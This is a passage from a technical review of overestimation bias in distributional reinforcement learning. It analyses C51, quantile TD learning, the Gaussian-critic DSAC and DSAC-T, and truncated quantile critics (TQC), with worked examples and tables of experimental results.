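C51 avoids invalid probabilities by using a softmax, but its gradient step does not preserve the equality either, even when the predictions are stored in a table. Suppose the prediction gives the returns 0, 1 and 2 the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both means are 0.5. A step of size 1 on the cross-entropy changes the three softmax inputs by −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, and the predicted mean rises to 0.547. If both distributions are reversed, so that both means are 1.5, the predicted mean falls to 1.453. *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kastner,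 Rowland and colleagues, 2025) proves that a version of this algorithm with rescaled gradients converges, but this does not imply that its means match those of Q-learning during learning.

Nonlinear functions such as neural networks have the same effect. In Lyle and colleagues' example, the atoms are −1, 0 and 1, and two weights determine the cumulative probabilities at −1 and 0 through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction gives each atom a probability of 1/3, and the target is certain to be 0. Both means are 0, so a mean learner would not change its estimate. The distribution learner's mean moves to about −0.05, because the second input feature is twice as large as the first and the same size of error changes the second cumulative probability more. If the first feature is the larger one, the mean moves to about 0.05.

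The direction of the other two breaks depends on the task. The quantile projection shifts the mean up or down depending on the skew of the return. A range that is too narrow lowers estimates of returns above it and raises estimates of returns below it. If an agent loses 1 at every step forever and γ is 0.99, the true return is −100, but C51 cannot estimate it below −10. It therefore overestimates the return by at least 90, and the maximum over actions does not cause this error.

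Small differences between the means can also grow, because once they change the preferred action in some state, the two agents collect different experience. The proof then no longer covers how their estimates compare. An agent such as C51 may overestimate more or less than DQN, and only measurements of their values can show which.

### What happened in the experiments

Lyle and colleagues tested the predictions on a 12-by-12 grid where an agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. They gave ordinary Q-learning and two categorical versions the same starting values and random seeds, but let each choose its own actions. The version that adjusts cumulative probabilities performed identically to Q-learning, as expected from the proof. The version that adjusts the probabilities of single atoms did better on some seeds and worse on others. On a chain of three states, this version ended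 up on worse paths more often than Q-learning. Some of its predicted probabilities were negative, and they did not sum to 1.

The experiments with linear features used CartPole and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. They encoded each state with Fourier features, which are cosine functions of the state's coordinates. The largest encoding for CartPole had 624 features. Each algorithm had its own best step size, and all used DQN's replay buffer and target network.

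DQN learned faster than either C51 or the version based on cumulative probabilities, and the version based on single probabilities did much worse. The gap was larger on Acrobot. The result for cumulative probabilities appears to contradict the linear theorem, which predicts a tie with DQN. Lyle and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their initialisation, which did not make the probabilities sum to 1. This is plausible, since a wrong total distorts how much each reward counts, but they did not rerun the test with probabilities that summed to 1.

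With fewer features the distributional agents performed poorly, while DQN managed both tasks with the second-smallest encoding, which has 80 features on CartPole. The linear theorem holds for any features, so crude features alone cannot explain why the agent with cumulative probabilities fell behind. They may explain why C51 did, because its softmax puts it outside the theorem. Suppose the return is certain and rises in proportion to one feature. The mean is then linear in that feature, but the probability of a return above 5 jumps from 0 to 1 at one point, and a few smooth features can represent that jump only roughly.

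The ranking changed when Lyle and colleagues replaced the fixed features with a two-layer neural network and trained all its layers. C51 generally did better than DQN on both tasks, although they eventually reached the same score. The agent with a linear output and no softmax did worse, and scored far below the others on Acrobot. All agents used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, because DQN had often diverged on CartPole under plain gradient descent.

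Lyle and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the softmax and from better learning in the earlier layers of the network. Two small control tasks give limited support for this, and the paper compares scores without checking the value estimates against returns. Where C51 learned faster, it may have had less biased values or only better features.

### When a different mean is a better one

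The proof does not apply to quantile methods. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, found that when values are stored in a table, quantile methods can estimate the mean more accurately than ordinary TD learning, so they can be useful even when only the mean is needed.

Their nine test environments combine three kinds of transitions (a fixed cycle, sparse random and dense random) with three kinds of rewards (fixed, normally distributed and exponentially distributed). Each learner made 1,000 updates under a fixed policy, and each experiment ran 1,000 times. With 128 quantiles and the best learning rate for each method, quantile learning had a lower mean squared error than TD learning in all six environments with random transitions, even those with fixed rewards. It also did better on the cycle with exponential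 rewards, but TD learning was far more accurate on the cycle with fixed rewards.

The size of the updates explains this. Unlike a quantile update, a TD update grows with the gap between target and estimate, so one extreme reward can throw the estimate far off. But in a deterministic environment, the limited size of quantile updates is a disadvantage, because the targets have no noise and TD learning can move its estimates all the way to them. On the cycle with normally distributed rewards, quantile learning improved steadily relative to TD learning as the researchers increased the noise. Its advantage was substantial when the rewards had infinite variance.

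Quantile learning pays for this with a mean that can be wrong even after endless training. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the paper bounds the final error for m quantiles by

(R_max − R_min) / (2m(1 − γ)²).

With rewards between −1 and 1 and 200 quantiles, the error bound is 0.5 at γ = 0.9 but 50 at γ = 0.99, which is half the largest possible return. The actual error is usually much smaller. In the experiments, 16 quantiles performed about as well as 128, though a single quantile did worse than TD learning in several environments.

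Limited updates are only part of the explanation. The researchers also tested a variant that makes quantile updates towards r + γ times the next state's mean, so it learns only the randomness of one step, as in Achab and colleagues' method. It did worse than full quantile learning, and worse than TD learning in several random environments. Its updates often had several times the variance. So predicting the whole return makes the mean less noisy in a quantile learner, whereas in a categorical table, choosing full or one-step targets doesn't affect the mean.

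The 2023 experiments evaluated fixed policies, so they could not show whether less noise in the means also reduces the bias of the maximum. The advantage appeared where transitions or rewards are random, but researchers have mostly tested distributional agents in nearly deterministic environments such as the Atari games, where the same results favour TD learning.

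## Gaussian critics and variance-scaled updates (DSAC)

In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020) make the best-known argument that learning a distribution reduces overestimation by itself. Their agent, DSAC, predicts a normal (Gaussian) distribution of returns, and the wider that distribution is, the less each update moves its mean. They conclude that the overestimation shrinks as well. The algebra is correct for a single update. Over many updates, however, the scaling amounts to a lower learning rate, which by itself delays the bias of the maximum without removing it. In their experiments, DSAC overestimated less than an ordinary agent with one critic, but three years later the same group gave it a second critic.

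### One update with a Gaussian critic

DSAC builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains an actor that chooses its actions partly at random. SAC adds an entropy bonus to the rewards to keep the actor exploring, and trains its two critics with clipped double Q-learning.

DSAC replaces SAC's two critics with one network. For each state and action, the network outputs the mean Q and the standard deviation σ of the return, bonus included. One update of the critic works as follows:

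1. An older copy of the actor proposes an action a′ in the next state s′.
2. An older copy of the critic gives a normal distribution for the return of a′, and DSAC draws one value z′ from it.
3. The target is y = r + γ(z′ + entropy bonus).
4. DSAC adjusts Q and σ by gradient descent to make y more probable under the predicted distribution.

The loss in the last step is (y − Q)²/(2σ²) + log σ. Its gradient pushes the mean in proportion to

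(y − Q)/σ²

and the standard deviation in proportion to

((y − Q)² − σ²)/σ³.

If the estimate is 5 and the target is 7, the gradient that moves the mean toward the target is 2 at σ = 1 and 0.125 at σ = 4. The standard deviation rises when the target is more than σ from the mean and falls when it is closer.

Both expressions become very large when σ is close to zero, so DSAC keeps σ at 1 or above. When it updates σ, it also clips the target to within 10 of the current mean. Duan and colleagues found that the final score on one task was somewhat sensitive to the clipping range, and that the best range depends on how large the returns are.

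*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* (2026) criticises DSAC because a normal distribution has a single peak and cannot represent returns with several peaks. This matters little for the Q-value, which is the mean return. If the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the best-fitting normal distribution has the correct mean of 5. The Gaussian critic therefore avoids the shift in the mean that quantile methods can introduce, and its mean differs from an ordinary critic's only because its update steps differ in size.

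The quantile-based algorithm of Ma and colleagues is also called DSAC. *OVD-Explorer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an extension of clipped double Q-learning with two critics, so the algorithm's results are not evidence about whether one distributional critic is enough. Here, DSAC refers only to the Gaussian algorithm.

### Why the bias per update shrinks

Duan and colleagues analyse Q-learning with a maximum over discrete actions and leave out the entropy bonus. Let η be the fraction of the gap between estimate and target that one ordinary update closes. For a neural network, η is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient of Q. Let b again be the average amount by which the maximum overshoots in the next state. The target is then γb too high on average, so one update leaves the estimate higher than a correct target would have left it by

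Δ = ηγb.

A Gaussian critic closes only η/σ² of the gap, and the same calculation gives

Δ_D = ηγb/σ² = Δ/σ².

With η = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and b = 0.5, an ordinary update adds about 0.05 of bias, while a Gaussian update with σ = 3 adds 0.0055.

Duan and colleagues also infer that σ becomes large, and updates become small, where the task is random or the estimates are poor. They infer this from DSAC's update, which on average leaves σ² unchanged when σ² equals the variance of the target plus the mean squared gap between the estimate and the target's mean. If the estimates have random errors, that gap includes both the errors and the overshoot.

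Errors add little to σ when returns are already random. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 3, the estimate's error has a variance of 1 and b is 0.5. Then σ² settles near 9 + 1 + 0.25, so σ is about 3.2, compared with 3 for a perfect estimate. The divisor therefore mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, while the bias comes from errors in the estimates.

σ does not increase when the estimate and the average target are too high by the same amount. If the true value is 10 but both are 15, the gap between them is zero, and σ is as small as it would be if both were 10.

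### Over many updates

Dividing the update by σ² slows learning from correct targets as much as from inflated ones. Suppose the true value is 10, the targets average 11, and the estimate starts at 5. With η = 0.1, ten ordinary updates bring the estimate to 8.91, while correct targets would have brought it to 8.26, so the bias is 0.65. With σ = 2, each update closes a quarter as much of the gap, and after ten updates the estimate is 6.34, with a bias of only 0.22. But this estimate is 3.7 below the true value, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary one. After 40 updates, the Gaussian critic's bias is 0.64, about the same as the ordinary critic's after ten.

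Both estimates end at 11 because the gradient vanishes only when the mean equals the average target, whatever σ is. The accumulated excess, γb/(1 − γ), does not depend on the step size either, so if b stays the same, a critic that learns more slowly reaches the same overestimate later.

Because a neural network cannot fit every state exactly, σ affects the values the critic converges to. States with a wide return distribution count for less in the loss, so the network fits the other states more closely. This may raise or lower the average bias, depending on which states have the most inflated targets.

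The σ in the divisor is for the state and action being updated, which come from the replay buffer. The overestimated action is the one the actor proposes in the next state. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FastDSAC* that a Gaussian critic is highly uncertain about actions far from its training data and that this dampens the updates. But uncertainty about the proposed action affects the divisor only indirectly. It widens the sampled targets, which over time increases the σ of the stored action.

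Δ_D is guaranteed not to exceed Δ only if σ is at least 1, which is why Duan and colleagues chose that floor. Whether σ exceeds 1 depends on the units of the reward. If the standard deviation of a return is half a dollar, σ is 0.5 in dollars, and without the floor, dividing by σ² would quadruple the bias per update. In cents, σ is 50 and the division shrinks the bias 2,500-fold, although the task is the same. An ordinary critic trained by plain gradient descent on the squared error would close the same fraction of the gap in either unit. Duan and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 0.2 in their experiments, which by their formula makes the bias per update 25 times larger relative to the value wherever σ stays above the floor.

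The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas DSAC trains with Adam. If σ were 10 everywhere, every gradient would shrink a hundredfold. This would slow plain gradient descent a hundredfold but barely affect Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Under Adam, noisy states still count for less than quiet ones in the same batch, and changes in σ during training still have an effect.

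### When smaller steps do reduce the bias

These objections assume that b is constant, and the best reply is that smaller steps can reduce b. An estimate that moves only slightly towards each target averages over more targets, so it is less noisy, and the maximum of less noisy estimates overshoots less. This argument is an inference from the equations of Duan and colleagues, who do not make or test it.

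Suppose a state has ten equally good actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward whose standard deviation is 2. If each update moves an action's estimate a fraction η of the way to the sampled reward, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a variance of η/(2 − η) times that of the reward. With η = 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.46, and the highest of the ten estimates is 0.71 too high on average. A Gaussian critic with σ = 2 divides the step by σ² = 4, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.22 and the highest estimate's average error to 0.35. Bootstrapping from the highest estimate then passes on about half as much overestimation.

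*Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) supports part of this reply. In tabular Q-learning with a constant learning rate, the estimates keep fluctuating around an average that differs from the correct values. For small learning rates, this difference is proportional to the learning rate. In two small grid worlds, the final error roughly doubled each time the learning rate doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.4. The estimates settled around their average faster with larger learning rates.

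Their theorem requires a single optimal policy, which rules out the tied actions that cause the most overestimation. The part of the bias proportional to the step size comes from correlation between successive samples and vanishes if they are independent. The maximum then contributes only a smaller, higher-order term. The result shows that step size affects the bias, but it does not measure overestimation specifically.

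*Understanding the Asymptotic Transience of Q-Learning via Distributional Expansion* (2026) splits the error in a Q-learning table, with learning rates that shrink towards zero, into random fluctuation, a bias that would exist without the maximum, and a displacement that the maximum causes. The displacement is transient, because after some random time the maximum adds nothing to it. An ordinary critic can therefore also lose this displacement, given a suitable schedule of learning rates and enough data.

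Smaller steps also don't remove errors caused by the form of the function approximator rather than by noise, such as those in van Hasselt's polynomial fits.

The original DSAC also loses part of the gain because its targets are noisier. Suppose every step gives a random reward with a standard deviation of 1, the task never ends, and γ is 0.99. An ordinary critic adds the next state's discounted mean return to the reward, so while the target network stays fixed, its target has a standard deviation of 1. DSAC instead adds a randomly drawn return, so its target has a standard deviation of 7.1, or about 50 times the variance. It also divides its update by the same factor of 50, so for small updates the two effects cancel and DSAC's estimate is as noisy as the ordinary critic's.

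DSAC's estimate would be half as noisy as the ordinary critic's if the rewards had a standard deviation of 2, and twice as noisy if the standard deviation were 0.5. Under plain gradient descent, the benefit therefore depends on the units of the reward, as the bound on the bias per update does.

### The measurements from 2020

Duan and colleagues compared four versions of SAC, which differ in how the critic learns, on simulated robots that learn to walk or run. DSAC has one Gaussian critic, and single-Q SAC has one ordinary critic. Standard SAC uses the smaller of two critics' estimates. Double-Q SAC trains two critics, each with its own actor, and uses each critic's values in the other's targets. The researchers ran each version with five random seeds. Every 20,000 iterations, they compared the critics' estimates with the discounted returns of ten test episodes, using at most the first 200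 states of each. The table shows the average bias from 1.5 to 3 million iterations, as a percentage of the true value.

| Task | DSAC | Single-Q SAC | SAC (clipped) | Double-Q SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | +5.3 | +15.9 | −10.2 | −4.6 |
| Ant | +3.5 | +9.2 | −4.1 | −16.7 |
| Walker2d | +17.7 | +943.8 | −1.5 | −12.8 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.3 | +1.6 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Comparing DSAC with single-Q SAC is the most direct test of the claim, since each has one critic. DSAC's bias was smaller on all four tasks, though still positive on three. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the single-Q results varied so much between seeds that the difference in bias is about one standard deviation.

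The +944 per cent bias on Walker2d exaggerates the contrast, because the agent that produced it had learned a poor policy. It scored 2,176 against DSAC's 6,920, so its bias was divided by a small true value. The bias also had a standard deviation of 684 percentage points across seeds. Overestimation may well have caused the poor policy.

DSAC's results are mixed against the agents with two critics. Its estimates were closer to the true value than clipped SAC's on Humanoid and HalfCheetah, and slightly closer on Ant. On Walker2d, clipped SAC was far more accurate, with an error of −1.5 per cent against DSAC's +17.7 per cent. Double-Q SAC was the most accurate of the four agents on Humanoid.

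DSAC's advantage is clearer in its scores than in its biases. It had the highest final score on all four tasks, with 10,824 on Humanoid compared with 9,019 for clipped SAC and 8,525 for single-Q SAC. Slower learning alone would be unlikely to produce this result, so the relative weighting of states probably helps. However, the experiments cannot separate the effect of that weighting from the effect of learning a distribution. A useful control would be single-Q SAC with a lower learning rate, or with each state's loss divided by a variance learned by a separate network.

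Duan and colleagues also put a single Gaussian critic into TD3, which has no entropy bonus. This version scored higher than TD3 on Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and matched it on Ant, but they report no value estimates for it. D4PG, an older agent that learns a distribution over fixed atoms, scored only 175 on Humanoid, so a distributional critic does not guarantee good performance.

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, provides a harder test of a single Gaussian critic. His agent trains the critic by the same kind of likelihood loss, so its mean updates are also divided by σ², and then subtracts a multiple of σ from the target as a separate correction. Setting the multiple to zero leaves the variance scaling on its own. Scores then fell well short of the best setting on several tasks:

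| Task | No correction | Best multiple of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,083 |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 3,364 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 |
| Walker2d | 4,299 | 6,306 |

Özalp reports that scores on these tasks were worse when the value errors tended to be positive, which he attributes to the agent correcting too little for overestimation. On three of his nine tasks, including HalfCheetah, the agent did best without any correction.

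His σ covers only the randomness of one step, so it is usually smaller than DSAC's, and he does not impose a floor of 1. The test is therefore only close to DSAC, but it shows that dividing by a learned variance is not enough to keep a single critic from overestimating.

### The three refinements of DSAC-T

*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) introduces DSAC-T, which makes three changes to DSAC because the original algorithm sometimes learned unstably and needed a new reward scale for each task.

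In the first change, DSAC-T computes the target for the mean from the mean of the next state's distribution, as an ordinary critic does, instead of from a randomly drawn return. This removes the noise that the original algorithm added to its targets. It also makes the role of the distribution easy to see, since the mean now follows SAC's ordinary update divided by σ². DSAC-T still uses the randomly drawn return, but only to update σ.

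Second, DSAC-T applies clipped double Q-learning to distributions. It trains two Gaussian critics and builds the target from the one with the smaller mean. The actor also trains on the smaller mean.

The third refinement removes the dependence on units. DSAC-T limits the targets for σ to within three times the average σ, where the old limit was a fixed number. It also multiplies the whole loss by a weight ω, a running average of σ² over the training batches. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the mean now moves in proportion to

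(ω/σ²)(y − Q).

If σ is the same in every state, the factor is 1 and the critic takes the same steps as in SAC. If all rewards are ten times larger, ω and σ² both grow a hundredfold and the factor stays the same. In tests on HalfCheetah with rescaled rewards, DSAC-T performed about equally well at every scale, while a version with a fixed limit and no weight struggled to learn when rewards were multiplied by 0.01 or 0.1.

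The explanation from 2020 no longer works once the weight is in place. If half the states in a batch have σ² = 1 and the other half σ² = 9, ω is 5, and the steps are 5 times the ordinary size in the first half and 0.56 times in the second, or 2.8 times on average. In general, the average of ω/σ² over a batch is at least 1 when ω is the batch average of σ², because the average of a positive quantity times the average of its reciprocal is never below 1. By the formula Δ/σ², DSAC-T would therefore add at least as much bias per update, on average, as a critic without a distribution, if η and b are the same in all states. Any reduction in its overestimation must come from the second critic, from less noise in the estimates or from the way it weights states against one another.

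### The bias table of DSAC-T

The 2023 experiments cover twelve tasks, again with five seeds each. They report the bias in units of return rather than as a percentage, and add the entropy bonus to the measured returns of agents that train with one. The 2020 paper describes its true values only as actual discounted returns. If those returns left out the bonus, and the policies had the negative entropy that the agents aim for, the 2020 percentages understate the overestimation of all four versions.

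The new table also includes DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an older agent with one ordinary critic and an actor that always picks the same action in a given state. These are the results for seven of the tasks:

| Task | Original DSAC | DSAC-T | SAC (clipped) | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | +207 | −42 | −82 | +49 |
| Ant | +39 | −11 | −25 | +89 |
| HalfCheetah | +73 | +24 | −5 | +32 |
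| Walker2d | +73 | −1 | −5 | +129 |
| Hopper | +2,172 | −7 | +252 | +547,666 |
| Inverted double pendulum | +77 | +3 | +6 | +57,632 |
| BipedalWalker, hardcore version | +126 | −30 | +80 | +617 |

The original DSAC overestimated values on all seven tasks, and on Hopper the overestimate was about as large as the value itself. If the agent earns its Hopper score of 3,098 evenly over 1,000 steps, the discounted return from the start is about 1,960 at that task's discount factor, γ = 0.999. The other tasks used γ = 0.99, at which bootstrapping multiplies each step's overestimate only a tenth as much.

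In these experiments, clipped SAC estimated values more accurately than the original DSAC on nine of the twelve tasks, whereas in the 2020 experiments DSAC was more accurate on three of four. On Humanoid, a score of 9,074 corresponds to a discounted value of roughly 900, so DSAC's overestimate of 207 is over 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in 2020. The later runs used smaller networks, a wider clipping limit and full-scale rewards. By the formula Δ/σ², full-scale rewards should have made the relative bias smaller. Because so many settings changed at once, the comparison is not a clean test, but it shows that the low bias of 2020 did not carry over to other settings.

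Duan and colleagues observe that the original DSAC overestimates less than DDPG overall, though both have one critic, and take this as a sign that learning a distribution partly counteracts overestimation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the distribution, because DDPG also lacks the entropy bonus and the stochastic policy, explores differently and visits different states. On Humanoid, DDPG scored 5,291 against DSAC's 9,074, so the two critics were estimating the values of very different policies.

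Even taken at face value, the comparison is evenly split, with DDPG showing the smaller bias on six of the twelve tasks, including Humanoid and HalfCheetah, and DSAC on the other six. DSAC's advantage comes from tasks such as Hopper and the inverted double pendulum, where DDPG's estimates grew far too large. The appropriate comparison is with single-Q SAC, which the 2020 paper included and the later one left out.

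DSAC-T and SAC are a better comparison, since both use the smaller of two critics' estimates. DSAC-T was more accurate on eight of the twelve tasks, most clearly on Hopper, where SAC overestimated by 252. Both agents underestimated on Humanoid and Ant, but DSAC-T's error was about half as large. A Gaussian critic may help for the reason given in the reply about smaller steps. If both critics' estimates are less noisy, the smaller one is less far below the true value, and the actor finds fewer errors to exploit.

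That would be an indirect benefit of the distribution, through better training. It is not evidence that variance scaling can replace a separate correction, and the designers of DSAC evidently did not think it could. They presented the original as a way to avoid a second critic, which also made training faster. In the revision, they added a second critic to reduce overestimation further, although this slowed training from 29.0 to 35.5 seconds per 1,000 iterations. Other designers avoid a second critic by truncating the upper end of the learned distribution, which is also a separate correction.

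An ablation on Humanoid supports the decision. Both the variant of DSAC-T with a single critic and the variant with randomly drawn targets for the mean learned less stably and scored lower than the full version. The paper reports only learning curves for these variants, so it is unknown how much of the fall in bias from +207 to −42 comes from the second critic.

The algorithm's successors have kept the second critic. Xue and colleagues adapted DSAC-T to humanoid robots that learn in many parallel simulations. They dropped the clipping of the targets for σ because their large batches kept training stable without it. They still used the smaller of two critics and the weight ω, although they too credit the learned variance with reducing overestimation.

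## Using the learned spread to correct the estimate (TQC and ADDQ)

Truncated quantile critics (TQC) and adaptive distributional double Q-learning (ADDQ) deliberately lower the target, as clipped double Q-learning does, and use the spread of the learned distribution to set the size of the correction. The corrections help on many tasks, but a wide distribution is only a rough sign that an estimate is too high.

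### How TQC builds its target

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, criticise the minimum in clipped double Q-learning as coarse and wasteful. An agent can take the minimum of two critics or of three, but of nothing in between, and it throws away every estimate except the lowest. TQC keeps the actor and entropy bonus of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and trains N quantile critics, each of which predicts M atoms in the same way as QR-DQN. The standard version has five critics with 25 atoms each. One update of the critics works as follows:

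1. The actor proposes an action a′ in the next state s′.
2. Older copies of the five critics each output 25 atoms for the return of a′. TQC pools the 125 atoms and sorts them.
3. It drops the highest ones, d for every critic. With d = 2, that is 10 of the 125, or 8 per cent.
4. It turns each remaining atom z into a target r + γ(z + entropy bonus).
5. It trains every critic on all 115 targets with the quantile Huber loss.

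Suppose two critics have four atoms each. The first predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8 (mean 5), and the second predicts 3, 5, 9 and 13 (mean 7.5). Dropping the two highest of the eight atoms removes 9 and 13, both from the second critic, and leaves a mean of 4.67. Dropping each critic's highest atom instead removes 8 and 13 and leaves a mean of 4.83. Kuznetsov and colleagues pool the atoms first so that if one critic overestimates far more than the others, most of the dropped atoms come from that critic.

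The actor trains on the mean of all the atoms. The critics learned from truncated targets, so truncating their predictions for the actor would apply the correction twice.

### The size of the correction

If the pooled atoms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, dropping the top 8 per cent lowers the mean by about 0.16σ at each backup. This is the standard normal density at 1.405, the point with 8 per cent of the distribution above it, divided by the remaining 92 per cent (0.149/0.92). With 25 atoms per critic, the correction is about 0.09σ at d = 1, 0.22σ at d = 3 and 0.34σ at d = 5. Changing d therefore adjusts the correction in much finer steps than adding critics to a minimum does.

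The pooled atoms are spread out because each critic predicts a range of returns and because the critics disagree with one another. Suppose each of the five critics predicts a single return, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction is then 1.16 too high on average, and all ten dropped atoms come from it. Dropping them lowers the pooled mean by 1.16 × 10/115 = 0.10 on average. The smaller of two such predictions would be 0.56 too low on average.

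On the simulated robots, the spread within each critic's predictions seems to have mattered more than the disagreement between critics. Kuznetsov and colleagues ranked the five critics in each state by how many atoms they lost, and the average shares of the dropped atoms were 35, 25, 18, 13 and 9 per cent. Identical critics would lose 20 per cent each, while if the critics were certain but disagreed, nearly all the dropped atoms would come from one of them. If the predictions are normal and equally wide, shares like these arise when the critics' means differ by only about a third of that width. Without the ranking, the shares were almost equal, so no critic consistently overestimated more than the others.

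### The single-state test and the simulated robots

Kuznetsov and colleagues tested TQC on a task they built with known true values. It has a single state and an action between −1 and 1. The average reward is a wave with several peaks, every reward has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and γ is 0.99. Each method learned from 50 evenly spaced actions, each tried once. They compared TQC, with up to 16 of 25 atoms dropped, to two alternatives: taking the average of 3 to 50 ordinary critics and taking the minimum of 2 to 10.

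Over 100 random seeds, the best TQC settings had the smallest bias and the least variation in error across actions. Methods whose errors were small and similar across actions tended to pick actions closer to the best one. But the test favours TQC because the noise is the same for every action, so truncation lowers all the value estimates by a similar amount. It does not show what happens when some actions are noisier than others.

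For the five simulated robots, the researchers report returns but not value errors. The table shows returns in thousands, averaged over ten seeds. TD3 is Fujimoto and colleagues' agent.

| Task | Atoms dropped per critic | TQC | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 | 3.71 | 2.86 | 3.31 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 18.09 | 12.41 | 15.12 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 7.03 | 5.76 | 5.11 |
| Ant | 2 | 8.01 | 6.16 | 5.68 |
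| Humanoid | 2 | 9.54 | 7.76 | 5.40 |

TQC had the highest return on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but Hopper. However, the researchers chose the number of dropped atoms separately for each task and gave TQC larger critic networks than SAC. On Humanoid, TQC took 36.8 seconds per 1,000 frames, compared with 10.7 for SAC. The method is still used, and *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* includes it, with d = 2, among the critic losses it describes.

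### An untruncated distributional critic

TQC did best on HalfCheetah with no truncation, which is odd for a method whose purpose is truncation. Its advantage on that task must come from the use of quantile critics, their number, or their size. The other four tasks needed a correction, and two ablations on Humanoid and Walker2d, with four seeds each, help separate the effect of that correction from the rest of the method.

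The first comparison changes SAC into TQC one step at a time, keeping two critics until the last step. Larger networks alone did not reliably help. Replacing the ordinary critics with quantile critics improved results on Walker2d and especially on Humanoid, although this agent still took its target from the critic with the smaller mean. Learning a distribution therefore helped even with the old correction, which supports the second claim but not the first. Replacing the minimum with truncation mainly made results more consistent across seeds. Pooling the critics' quantiles before truncating worked best on Humanoid, while truncating before pooling seemed better on Walker2d. Increasing the number of critics from two to five helped on both tasks.

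The second ablation kept all five critics and varied only d, from 0 to 5. Kuznetsov and colleagues found truncation essential, with the best results at d = 2 or 3. At d = 0 the agent averages five distributional critics and makes no other correction, so this setting tests directly whether learning a distribution is enough. It was not enough on these two tasks, even though averaging five critics already reduces the noise in the estimates.

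*Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on six tasks with ten seeds. Without truncation, TQC was much worse on three of them and unstable on Ant. Dropping two atoms per critic was the best fixed choice overall but clearly worse on two tasks. Dropping five was competitive on only two tasks.

A single truncated critic beat the previous best agents on Humanoid, although ensembles did better still, with little gain beyond about three critics. Kuznetsov and colleagues also tried to match TQC by varying the number of critics over which SAC takes its minimum, but no number improved on the published results. The number of atoms hardly mattered as long as each critic had at least 15 and the share of dropped atoms stayed the same.

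### When the returns really are random

Truncation lowers an estimate more when the return varies more. Kuznetsov and colleagues consider this an advantage, but whether it is one depends on how much data the agent has.

Suppose a state has ten equally good actions whose returns have a standard deviation of σ, and the agent estimates each action's value by averaging n tries. The highest average exceeds the true value by about 1.54σ/√n. After ten tries each, the excess is 0.49σ, and dropping the top 8 per cent of the atoms removes only a third of it. After 100 tries it is 0.15σ, and the same truncation is almost exactly right. After 10,000 tries it is 0.015σ, and the correction is ten times too large. The learned distribution looks much the same in all three cases, because its width reflects the aleatoric uncertainty of the returns, not the epistemic uncertainty about their mean.

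Truncation lowers the estimate even when there is no overestimation to correct, and bootstrapping compounds the error. Suppose a task has one action, γ is 0.99, and each step gives a random reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The true value is 100, and there is no maximum over actions to inflate the estimate. Dropping the top 8 per cent of the target distribution at every backup narrows it, so its standard deviation settles near 2 instead of the true 7.1. The narrowing limits how much each cut lowers the mean, but if the distributions stay close to normal, the estimate still ends up roughly 30 too low.

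Truncation also treats rare gains and rare losses differently. If a return is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, two of its 25 quantiles are 10 and the rest are 0. Dropping the two largest quantiles removes both tens, so an action worth 1 on average enters the target as 0. If the return is −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, dropping the two largest lowers the mean of the quantiles only from −1.2 to −1.3.

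An agent trained this way can avoid risks it should accept. Suppose it can move to a state where the best action returns 6 on average with a standard deviation of 10, or to a state where the return is always 5. Ignoring discounting, the truncated target for the first state is 6 − 1.6 = 4.4, so the agent prefers the second. Once in the first state, it would rank the actions correctly because the actor uses untruncated values, but the truncated targets steer it away from that state.

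Özalp argues that the spread of the whole return is not directly related to overestimation, and his agent penalises only the randomness of a single step. The agent still avoids risk. He tested it on a navigation task where the straight path is best on average but crosses a zone with a small chance of a large penalty. Agents with larger penalties on the spread went around the zone, though he ran only one seed per setting, as an illustration. In a lunar-landing simulation with the strongest wind and turbulence, the score fell from 266 without a penalty to −78 when he subtracted half a standard deviation from each target.

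The five robots in the TQC experiments move in a simulator without random disturbances, so most of the randomness in their returns comes from the agent's own changing policy. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much truncation harms performance when the environment itself is random. Kuznetsov and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that little is known about the connection between aleatoric uncertainty and overestimation, and left the question to future work.

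### Tuning the truncation during training

If the best number of atoms to drop varies by task, from 0 to 5 per critic, a researcher has to train the agent several times on each new task to find it. In 2021, two groups independently replaced this search with agents that compare the critics' estimates with recent returns, then drop more atoms when the estimates are too high and fewer when they are too low.

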